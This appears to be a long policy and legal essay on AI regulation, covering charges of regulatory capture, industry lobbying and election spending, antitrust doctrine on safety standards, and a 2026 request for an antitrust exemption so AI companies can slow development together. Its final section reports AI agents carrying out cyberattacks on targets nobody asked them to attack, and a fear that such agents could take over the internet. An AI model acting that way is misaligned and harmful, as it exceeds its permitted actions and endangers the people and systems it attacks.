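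A safety rule that excludes competitors may still be worth having. Suppose weaker competition costs customers $1 billion a year, and the rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if it reduces the yearly chance of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so people who agree about the rule's effect on start-ups can still disagree about whether to have it, depending on how dangerous they think the models are.

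Congress also has to ask whether another rule would give the same protection with less harm to competition. Anthropic's framework suggests paying for independent evaluations with public money or a common industry fund. A fund that small developers could use without contributing much would remove most of the fixed cost that Sacks objects to. It would not shorten the wait for an answer, which depends on the number of qualified evaluators.

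## Is the charge of regulatory capture itself a lobbying strategy?

David Sacks and Marc Andreessen accuse large AI developers of wanting rules that would shield them from competition. Both men made their careers in venture capital, and Andreessen's firm has invested heavily in AI companies that such rules could slow down. Supporters of regulation therefore accuse them of protecting their own interests. An investor who says a law would create a cartel may win over people who dislike big companies and would normally want them regulated, while complaining that it would cut his profits would persuade hardly anyone.

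Some people use the term "reverse regulatory capture" for the tactic in which companies or investors complain of capture to avoid regulation. It should work best on people who deeply distrust corporate power, because they are also the most afraid that corporations will influence an agency, and so they may end up opposing the only rules that would restrain the companies they distrust.

The suggested remedy is to be as suspicious of a company that fights a rule as of one that requests it. It helps to check what people said before they had money at stake, and whether their views changed when their investments did. The phrase "reverse regulatory capture" deserves the same suspicion, since a developer that wanted a protective rule could use it to dismiss honest critics.

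### Who opposed which rules

AI companies have often supported regulation in general while opposing binding rules. In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. A month later, it emerged that OpenAI had lobbied European officials not to classify its GPT models as "high risk" under the EU AI Act, a label that would have brought stricter duties. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) recounts that Google wanted the Act to exclude open-source software, and that the final text exempts much of it.

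In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout the bill. Anthropic requested changes, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it that September.

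Opponents often said that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups, although the cost threshold exempted nearly all of them. The objection was more plausible for start-ups that built on other companies' open-weight models, because a developer worried about liability might have stopped publishing its weights.

The next campaign tried to stop states from regulating AI at all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters tried again that November with an amendment to the annual defence bill and a draft executive order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration's Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* describes both and reports Senator Brian Schatz's promise that Democrats would block the defence bill if it contained the amendment. Congress left the amendment out, but President Trump signed an order in December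 telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court.

By June 2026 some of the industry wanted federal rules after all. The Trump administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic's strongest models and pressed OpenAI to limit a new model to approved partners. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier companies thought these improvised controls were worse than anything President Biden had proposed. *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that a trade group's policy chief saw a "real need for a formal process". These companies may have learned something about regulation, but their interests had also changed.

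AI developers split most clearly over a proposal the Massachusetts Senate passed in July 2026, which would make large developers hire independent evaluators to test for catastrophic risks every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports the disagreement. According to CFi.CN's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), a Chinese news digest, the proposal covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, makes the results public and allows fines of up to $3 million, but the state could not halt a company's work because of the evaluators' findings.

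Anthropic supported the proposal because it thought companies should not judge their own safety. OpenAI warned that such frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could reduce the danger. It preferred the yearly audits that Illinois requires, which mainly check whether a company follows its own safety guidelines. OpenAI was therefore asking for a weaker test as well as a less frequent one.

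The proposal is part of a larger economic development bill, but the House version has no such provision. Mendelsohn (2026) writes in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that negotiators had not settled the bill by early December, and that it will lapse if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January.

### Money on both sides

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025. Their total since the start of 2024 was about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports these figures from official disclosures.

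The table gives figures for individual companies. The figures for the first half of the year come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, and Meta's figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million, nearly double a year earlier |
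| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million, nearly triple a year earlier |
| Microsoft | January–June | About $5 million |
| Google | January–June | About $6.5 million |
| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million |

These totals don't separate lobbying for AI rules from lobbying against them, and the companies also lobby on other issues, such as data centres. Anthropic has outspent OpenAI while asking for stricter rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for secure AI, exaggerated when he told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

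Much more money has gone into elections. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on an election if it acts independently of the candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and investors in the company. One of its aims is to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

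A rival network, Public First, says it wants tighter regulation. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections.

Sledge found in federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that (42%) for or against one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and lost in June. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million before the midterms, including donations to groups that do not disclose their donors. That total includes both OpenAI's side and Anthropic's.

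The AI super PACs' spending slowed after the primaries. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although it had reported $34 million in hand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. If they are right, the donors gained less influence than they had hoped.

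### Asking for more evidence

Companies can also resist a rule by saying the science is not ready. Yew and Judge examine how AI firms use safety research to make this argument. In 2023, OpenAI described methods for evaluating AI risks as "nascent" and urged governments to help improve them. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, cited this immaturity as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yet both companies' voluntary safety policies relied on evaluations to decide when a model needed stronger protection. Yew and Judge argue that companies present evaluations as rigorous enough to make voluntary promises credible but too immature to support binding law.

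The two positions are compatible, because a rough test may be good enough to make a company cautious but too unreliable to justify a fine. Yew and Judge do not argue that the safety work is useless or that companies misdescribe it. But a company that asks for delay should be able to say what would end the delay. Amodei dropped the objection in June 2026, when he called for mandatory testing.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, compare demands for proof with the "deny and delay" tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They put a 2024 letter against SB 1047 from members of Congress beside statements by a doctor defending tobacco in 1965 and a sceptic of climate action in 1990, and the arguments are hard to tell apart. But the similarity doesn't make the 2024 letter wrong, since tobacco was already killing people in large numbers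 by 1965, while nobody had observed an AI catastrophe by 2024. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

They also found that an article calling for evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom did not disclose their ties to companies that regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice president for AI research. Readers should have known about these ties, but the ties don't refute the article.

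Casper and colleagues more usefully distinguish rules that limit what developers may do with AI from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a poor reason to postpone incident reports, because they would reduce that ignorance. The paper lists 15 measures of the second kind, and by its authors' count the United States had fully adopted one by February 2025. California, New York and Illinois have since made some of these measures law, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

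Reporting duties also cost newcomers little, so anyone who opposes even these as premature or as a barrier to entry needs a better argument.

### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper for the 2026 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to map how the industry influences regulation. They listed 27 "capture mechanisms", such as lobbying, private meetings, hyping a technology and ignoring existing law, and then looked for them in 100 news articles.

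The researchers drew 25 of the articles from a pool that experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from periods around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. Two researchers read each article separately and then resolved their disagreements. They found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the articles from the experts' pool and 170 in the Reuters reports. Only 11 articles contained none.

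They also recorded the arguments for industry's position that the articles reported. The most common, in 16% of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%, and appeals to the national interest, such as the fear of falling behind in a race, came next.

The number 249 is weak evidence of how common capture is. The two researchers initially chose exactly the same labels for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They agreed after discussion, but another team might have agreed on different labels. The results also depended heavily on who picked the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' set but 3% of the Reuters set, and people moving between government and industry jobs appeared in 24% and 5%, respectively. Reporters can cover public disputes more easily than private meetings, so even the Reuters figures may miss a lot of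 influence exerted in private.

Many of the 27 mechanisms would also fall far short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. A company that complains about unfair rules is taking part in politics, and officials may ignore it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the extent of capture or test whether any mechanism changed a rule.

The study doesn't discuss what its list of arguments implies for the lobbying-strategy reply. None of the 11 recurring arguments it found was the charge that regulation protects incumbents. In these articles, industry mostly fought rules by citing innovation, competitiveness and bureaucracy. So the study supports the claim that companies resist regulation, but not that they usually do it by warning of capture. However, its Reuters articles stop in March 2025, before Sacks made his best-known accusations.

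*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI to find out whether businesses overwhelm officials with technical material. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper concludes that public comments alone are probably not how industry controls the information that officials receive. It did not measure whose comments changed the rules, and companies with private access to officials may not need to cite evidence in public comments.

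### How to judge an interested claim

Someone with a stake in a rule can still be right about it. If a rule would shut out small developers, their investors would be among the first to notice and would have good reason to say so. The speaker's stake should change how much weight a listener gives to the accusation when no evidence accompanies it.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a proposed rule would exclude small rivals. An investor who would lose money under the rule would call it capture 95% of the time if it did exclude them, and 90% of the time if it didn't. His accusation should raise the reader's estimate only to about 51%. A scholar with nothing at stake might make the same accusation 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Her accusation should raise the estimate to 75%. The investor's accusation is very weak evidence, but any cost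 figures he offers are worth checking as carefully as hers.

Some people who warn of capture do not fit the view that the charge is a lobbying strategy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, warns that lawmakers rushing to protect the public from AI may expose it to the "subtler and more enduring danger" of capture. Birhane and colleagues want stronger regulation, as does the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* objects to the "narrative attack" on AI rules. These critics mainly fear corrosive capture, in which industry weakens regulation, so their warnings give little support to Andreessen's claim that safety rules would create a cartel.

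People's actions can help separate a sincere warning about capture from a tactical one. An accuser worried about small companies should be able to name a rule that would hurt them less, such as one with a higher revenue threshold or publicly funded evaluations. A promise to support some future federal law is too vague to count. OpenAI did better in Massachusetts by naming an existing law it could accept. A person may also oppose all AI regulation on principle, but then capture is not their main objection.

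Supporters of a rule should be willing to bear its burdens. Under the Massachusetts proposal, Anthropic would face the same evaluations and fines as OpenAI. This is some evidence that Anthropic's support is sincere, though a company can still gain from a rule that burdens its rivals more. Anthropic's leaked federal draft is evidence against its sincerity, because the draft would have made it hard for the government to block a model, including Anthropic's own.

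Who pays for a claim also matters. A campaign advertisement from Leading the Future or Public First deserves less trust than an independent study with open data. But funding can be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

Competitors' positions may be the most informative evidence, because they have money at stake and understand the business. If the Massachusetts proposal protected large developers as a group, Google and OpenAI should have welcomed it. Their opposition suggests that they see it as a burden, but the proposal could still give Anthropic alone an advantage, since Anthropic might already be doing more of the required testing. A developer with slightly less than $500 million in revenue would also be worth asking, because it would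 soon have to hire evaluators while trying to catch up with all three companies.

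## What can antitrust law reach when safety rules are used against rivals?

If a large developer uses AI safety rules to hurt its competitors, whether antitrust law can help them depends more on who imposes the restriction than on the developer's motive. The developer is mostly safe from antitrust liability when the government imposes the restriction, however hard the developer lobbied for it. But if the developer and other companies impose it themselves, through a private standard or an agreement, they can be liable even if they sincerely worry about safety. The law is least predictable when an agency supervises what companies do without ordering it, and the wording of an AI statute would matter most in those cases.

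### Lobbying for a law that hurts competitors

In *Noerr* (1961), truckers sued a group of railways over a publicity campaign for truck weight limits, a kind of law Stigler later studied. The railways had claimed in circulars, speeches and newspaper articles that heavy trucks damaged the roads and created traffic hazards. The truckers lost, even though the railways' main purpose was to hurt them.

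In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Justice William Brennan restated the U.S. Supreme Court's rule that people who ask for a restriction have absolute immunity from antitrust liability if the restriction results from valid government action. A publicity campaign for legislation keeps its immunity even if it uses unethical and deceptive methods, because the Sherman Act "condemns trade restraints, not political activity". *Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to requests for executive action, and *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972) extended it to proceedings before agencies and courts.

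If the three largest AI developers jointly persuaded Congress to require approval for every model above a low computing threshold, a start-up ruined by the delay could not recover damages from them under antitrust law, even if their emails showed that they wanted to ruin it.

The main exception is for shams, in which a company doesn't want the government action it requests and is using the process itself to harm competitors. In *California Motor Transport*, trucking companies had allegedly opposed their competitors' applications for operating rights repeatedly, whatever the merits. An AI developer might similarly object each time a start-up sought approval for a model. Each objection could delay the start-up by months, even if the agency rejected it. A court could treat a series of baseless objections as a sham, but probably not if the objections had some merit and the developer wanted the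 agency to act on them.

Companies also have less freedom to mislead an agency or a court than to mislead the public. Judge Greene relied on this difference when he let the government challenge what AT&T had told the FCC about Datran. A developer would therefore take a greater risk by knowingly giving officials false test results for a competitor's model than by running a misleading advertisement about that model.

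In *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991), a dispute over a city's billboard rules, the Supreme Court rejected another exception, for officials who conspire with a company to exclude its competitors. The Court had hinted at such an exception in 1972. The ruling is a serious problem for the backstop argument, because it puts the purest form of Stiglerian capture mostly beyond the reach of antitrust law.

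### The letter about a boiler part

Companies get much less protection when they manipulate a private standard. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a nonprofit, publishes safety codes for industry. Its boiler code requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler without enough water can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer with a version that included a time delay.

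John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), he and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin himself, who drafted a reply saying that a delay gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. A full-time employee signed the reply and sent it on ASME's stationery without checking it.

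The answer didn't follow from the code, because a device placed high enough on the boiler can delay briefly and still cut off the fuel in time. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code. ASME later told Hydrolevel that the code did not forbid time delays, but customers remained wary. An internal investigation cleared everyone without discovering James's role, which became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold its assets for salvage.

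The Supreme Court held ASME liable for what its volunteers did in its name, even though they weren't trying to benefit it. Justice Harry Blackmun reasoned that only ASME could prevent such abuses systematically. If it were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about what its volunteers were doing.

In dissent, Justice Lewis Powell pointed out that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to potentially crippling damages. His worry is fair for AI too, because a small nonprofit that interprets safety tests might stop doing so rather than risk a lawsuit. But the majority did not decide how it would treat a good-faith interpretation reasonably supported by health or safety concerns, and a standards body should not find it hard to stop people from answering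 inquiries they wrote themselves.

### Packing the meeting

*Allied Tube* is a harder case because the safety concern was real. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the most influential electrical code in the United States. In 1980, almost all conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls, was steel. A manufacturer wanted the code to allow plastic conduit, and one of the association's expert panels agreed. There was some scientific reason to fear that plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire.

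The association's members would decide by majority vote at their annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against plastic. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them where to sit and when to vote. Plastic lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, plastic would have won by 390 to 164 without their votes.

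The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found Allied liable and awarded the plastic manufacturer $3.8 million, which the law triples to $11.4 million. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987.

Allied argued that it had been lobbying, since many state and local governments routinely turn the code into law. Brennan called the case "close to the line" but rejected the argument. He held that a company with a financial interest has no immunity if it helps make the decision in a private body of market participants. Allied could have lobbied legislatures directly, or presented accurate evidence to the association, without losing its protection. Justices White and O'Connor dissented because they thought writing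 a code for governments to adopt deserved even more protection than the railways' campaign.

Allied lost its immunity for only part of the harm. Builders, insurers and testing laboratories avoided conduit that the code left out, even where no law required them to, and the jury awarded the conduit's manufacturer damages for the sales it lost as a result. The jury awarded nothing for sales lost because governments adopted the code.

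The same division would matter a great deal in AI. A body run by large developers might write a safety test that a model can pass only if its developer monitors every conversation. Open-weight models would fail, because their developers can't see how people use them. Suppose one of these developers loses $30 million in sales to hospitals and insurers that choose to follow the standard, and another $100 million after a federal agency makes it compulsory. If the large developers rigged the standard, the company could sue over the $30 million and perhaps collect $90 million in tripled damages. It would probably get nothing for the $100 million. Antitrust can therefore do less about how industry wrote a standard when an agency adopts it as law sooner.

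A company could not win an antitrust case merely by showing that it had failed the test. Brennan accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and their procedures prevent interested members from biasing the result. An AI standards body could therefore limit the votes held by any group of developers, make people with a conflict of interest step aside, and let a company appeal to experts who don't work for its competitors. Following its own rules would not be enough if those rules let someone fill the meeting with supporters.

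### When the industry runs a state board

Under the state-action doctrine, a state can restrict competition without violating federal antitrust law. This immunity could become a loophole if a state gave its power to the industry. Volokh (2010) argued that courts are less likely to grant the immunity to industry regulators with excessive conflicts of interest, and more likely to find an antitrust violation.

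*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) concerned a state board, controlled by practising dentists, that had tried to stop non-dentists from selling teeth-whitening services. The Supreme Court held that a state board controlled by active members of the profession it regulates is immune from antitrust law only if the state actively supervises it.

A state would face the same problem if it reserved most seats on an AI safety board for employees of large developers. If the board ordered a small competitor to withdraw a model, the competitor could bring an antitrust claim unless state officials had the power to review the decision and used that power. The simplest way to avoid this is to appoint board members who don't work in the industry.

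The ruling does little to constrain federal agencies. An antitrust plaintiff can't sue the Commerce Department for refusing to approve a model, even if the department's officials all used to work for one developer. It is less clear whether a plaintiff could sue private evaluators with a federal licence, as in the July FRONTIER Act. An evaluator that conspired with one developer to fail another's model would resemble ASME more than a government department, but a court would want to know how much of the decision Congress had given it.

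### Agreements between competitors

Competing developers might also agree on a restriction directly, without a standards body or a regulator. A safety argument would then help them little, as the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) shows. The society banned competitive bidding through a code of ethics that told engineers to withdraw from a job if the client insisted on comparing prices before choosing someone. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, saw no need to find out whether price competition really endangered the public.

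Stevens's reasoning depends on what "reasonable" means in the rule of reason. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids "every" contract in restraint of trade, but every contract restrains somebody, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. Stevens traced the idea to an English case of 1711 about a baker who sold his business and promised not to compete with the buyer nearby for a limited time. The promise temporarily deprived customers of a possible alternative. But if bakers could not make such promises, buyers would pay less for a bakery, and people would have less reason to build one up. A court using the rule of reason weighs market effects like these and doesn't weigh competition against public safety.

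Stevens noted that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm if defective. An exception for dangerous products would therefore amount to repealing the Act, and anyone who wants one should ask Congress. He assumed that competition generally improves safety along with other aspects of quality, because customers can choose between offers. This assumption is weak for frontier AI, where the people at risk may not be customers, but a judge would still have to follow the precedent.

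The decision still lets companies consider safety. An engineer acting alone may refuse to quote a price until he understands a project. Stevens added in a footnote that courts had upheld some joint restrictions on marketing a hazardous product, where the restrictions had no anticompetitive effect and reasonably served to protect the public or shield the seller from lawsuits. Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, wanted to leave professions slightly more flexibility.

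Genuine joint safety work should usually fit within these limits. Suppose five developers each pay $4 million of the $20 million cost of designing a test for whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. They publish the test for anyone to use and warn one another about ways to defeat common safeguards. Each still decides for itself which models to release, when, and at what price. Their collaboration makes safety cheaper to provide and easier for customers to compare, which counts in its favour under the rule of reason.

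Companies that agree on a safety standard would face more antitrust risk if they also agreed to refuse business to any company whose model had not met it. *Allied Tube* notes that courts scrutinise joint efforts to enforce a private standard more strictly than agreement on the standard itself. Discussing prices or release dates at a safety meeting would add to the risk, and so would promising to slow down together. The plaintiffs in a 2026 lawsuit allege such a promise.

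### When regulation displaces antitrust without saying so

A developer could defend a restriction by pointing out that a regulator already oversees it. If the regulatory statute doesn't mention antitrust, courts have to decide whether it and antitrust law can operate together. The leading cases concern the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading.

In *Silver* (1963), the New York Stock Exchange had shut out a securities dealer without a fair hearing. The Supreme Court let his antitrust claim proceed because the SEC had no power to review such decisions and no other law served the purpose of antitrust. In *Gordon* (1975), the Court found that stockbrokers' agreement on fixed commissions was implicitly immune from antitrust law, because the SEC had the power to supervise those commissions. The SEC was about to prohibit some of the fixed rates, but it could allow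 them again later. The immunity therefore applied even while securities law and antitrust law might both prohibit the same conduct.

*Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007) involved ten investment banks that had sold the first public shares of several hundred technology companies. Sixty investors alleged that the banks had jointly forced customers to pay more for popular shares, for instance by making them promise to buy additional shares later at rising prices. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Stephen Breyer threw out the antitrust claims even though he assumed that the SEC had disapproved of these practices and would continue to do so.

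Breyer worried that juries would make mistakes. The SEC prohibited a bank from asking what a customer would pay for more shares immediately after the sale, but encouraged it to ask about the customer's plans for the next several months. The same conversation might be evidence of lawful or unlawful conduct. Different juries would interpret such evidence differently, and banks facing triple damages would avoid lawful cooperation too. Breyer also thought antitrust was less necessary because the SEC enforced its own rules, investors could sue under securities law, and the SEC had to consider competition when it made policy.

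The table applies his four considerations to a hypothetical AI safety agency that supervises testing.

| Consideration | Share sales in *Credit Suisse* | Joint safety testing by AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the conduct at the heart of what the regulator oversees? | Yes | Yes for testing, no for prices |
| Does the regulator have authority over it? | Yes, over almost every detail | Depends on the statute |
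| Does the regulator use that authority? | Yes, through rules and enforcement | Not until the agency has staff and rules |
| Would antitrust seriously conflict with the regulation? | Yes, because lawsuits would deter useful cooperation | Quite possibly, if the agency encourages developers to share results |

Agreements on AI prices would probably remain open to antitrust challenge. But a testing scheme that excludes rivals might become immune once the agency began supervising it, which is when a captured agency could do the most harm.

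Lawyers disagree about how much *Credit Suisse* changed. The Congressional Research Service's *“Clear Incompatibility” Between Antitrust and Securities Laws Implies Antitrust Immunity* treats the decision as reaffirming earlier law. A commentary from Competition Policy International argues that Breyer's test, whether the two bodies of law are "clearly incompatible", weakens the older requirement of "plain repugnancy" and encourages regulated industries to seek more immunity. *Gordon* gives the first view some support, because the Court had already granted immunity there for conduct that both sets of law might forbid. But the SEC might later have allowed the agreement in *Gordon*. Breyer gave much more weight to the risk that juries would misjudge conduct that the SEC disapproved of, and defendants in almost any technical industry, including AI, could raise the same concern.

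An older rule protects prices that companies have filed with a regulator. In *Square D v. Niagara Frontier Tariff Bureau* (1986), the Supreme Court refused to let customers sue trucking companies for triple damages for allegedly conspiring on rates filed with the Interstate Commerce Commission. This filed-rate rule should matter little in AI unless Congress also lets the agency regulate what developers charge.

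### A savings clause and its limits

Congress can prevent implied immunity with a savings clause. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 contains a strong one, which provides that nothing in the Act shall "modify, impair, or supersede the applicability of any of the antitrust laws". The Act also required established local telephone companies to share their networks with newcomers.

In late 1999, phone companies new to the New York market complained that Verizon, which owned the local network, was failing to fill their orders. Federal and state regulators investigated, and within months Verizon had agreed to pay the Treasury $3 million and owed its competitors $10 million. The day after Verizon settled with the FCC, a law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T filed an antitrust suit. The firm alleged that Verizon filled competitors' orders late, or not at all, to discourage customers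 from switching to them.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the law firm in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that the savings clause ruled out implied immunity, for which the Act would otherwise have been "a good candidate". But he read the clause as preserving only claims that antitrust law already recognised. Breaking the new duty to share was not in itself an antitrust violation, so the firm had to show that Verizon's conduct would have violated the Sherman Act even without that duty.

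The law firm's claim was difficult to win because antitrust law seldom requires a company to help its competitors. Its best precedent was *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The owner of three ski mountains had for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of a fourth, then cancelled it and refused to sell its competitor tickets even at the full retail price. Its refusal of profitable business suggested that it wanted to hurt the competitor. Verizon, by contrast, had shared its network only because the law required it to. Scalia wrote that *Aspen Skiing* was "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and declined to go beyond it.

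He then used regulation as a reason not to expand antitrust law. If a regulator already deters and remedies harm to competition, an antitrust suit adds little. It can also do harm, since a judge may mistake a technical failure for an attempt to exclude rivals and would have to supervise the details of network sharing for years. The savings clause kept antitrust law in force, but the regulation still counted against the plaintiff. The government's suit against AT&T might be harder to win today, at least in part, because AT&T too had connected its competitors largely under orders from the FCC and the courts.

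An AI start-up's claim against a large developer would depend largely on whether the developer had already been selling what the start-up wants. Suppose the developer sells access to its model to anyone who pays, then cuts off one start-up that has begun to compete with it and says the start-up's safeguards are inadequate. That resembles *Aspen Skiing*, and the start-up could try to prove that safety was a pretext. If the start-up instead wanted the model's weights or the developer's internal safety tools, which the developer had never sold to anyone, *Trinko* would probably defeat the claim.

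Some scholars want antitrust to have a larger role than these decisions allow. Stacey Dogan and Mark Lemley want it to keep policing "regulatory gaming", in which a company uses a neutral or well-meant rule to exclude competitors. The letter about the boiler part is a good example, because the underlying safety rule was sound. Howard Shelanski has argued that *Trinko* and *Credit Suisse* went too far in letting regulation replace antitrust.

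The facts of *Trinko* do not help the critics much, because the regulators acted within months and had a statute aimed directly at competition. The critics are more convincing about an AI safety agency, whose staff would be looking for dangerous models and might not notice that a test had been designed to exclude a rival.

### What an AI statute would need to say

A law meant to keep antitrust as a backstop should mention antitrust by name. The securities statutes preserved "any and all other rights and remedies", which Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *Credit Suisse*, thought plainly included antitrust, but the majority disagreed. Copying the antitrust savings clause in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 would be much safer.

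Drafters should also address Scalia's and Breyer's treatment of regulation as a reason to limit antitrust. Congress might tell the AI agency to consider competition, hoping to protect start-ups. But Breyer counted the SEC's duty to consider competition as a reason why investors needed antitrust less, so a similar duty for the AI agency could weaken start-ups' position in court. To prevent this, the statute should say that courts may not dismiss or narrow an antitrust claim because the agency has authority over the conduct, has approved a model, or has considered competition.

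A further provision could say that private standards organisations and licensed evaluators do not gain immunity when the government uses their work, and that companies remain liable for rigging a standard even after an agency adopts it. This would go beyond *Allied Tube* and might let the open-weight developer in the earlier example sue over the whole $130 million. Companies might challenge the provision as unconstitutional, arguing that it punishes them for petitioning the government. Requiring balanced membership and an independent appeal before the agency may adopt a standard would be less risky.

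If Congress wants large developers to give competitors access to resources such as test data or computing power, it has to create that duty and say who can enforce it, because a clause like the one in the 1996 Act only preserves existing antitrust claims. The AI safety statute should also protect a developer that does exactly what the agency orders, since no company should owe triple damages for obeying the law. That protection should cover only what the order requires, not anything else the companies agree on while carrying it out.

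No savings clause would make ordinary lobbying an antitrust violation. *Noerr*'s protection for lobbying rests partly on the right to petition the government, which Congress cannot simply remove. To guard against a developer that persuades the agency to adopt a bad rule, the statute would need other tools, such as penalties for false evidence, a public record of meetings with officials, and a right for excluded companies to challenge the rule in court.

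## Should AI companies get an antitrust exemption to slow down together?

Some frontier AI companies have already asked for relief from antitrust law, though Congress has not yet created an agency to oversee them. The dispute over that request began in September 2026 and is the closest thing so far to a real test of the backstop argument.

### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet. He thought even an extra year or two before models became that dangerous would give researchers time to make them much safer.

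His plan had three steps. Anthropic committed, without waiting for its competitors, to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Only the agreement between companies raises an antitrust problem. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of agreement were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated the talks "or at least" enabled them (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Officials would not have to take part, but they would have to grant a narrow waiver for certain safety discussions.

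He used "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they had done so. He did not ask for permission to stop training models.

But a waiver for discussions would not be enough for the plan. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, so companies that talked under a waiver and then agreed on a speed limit could still be sued over the limit. The request seems to have broadened to include such agreements. According to Law360, AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a "broad exemption" that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

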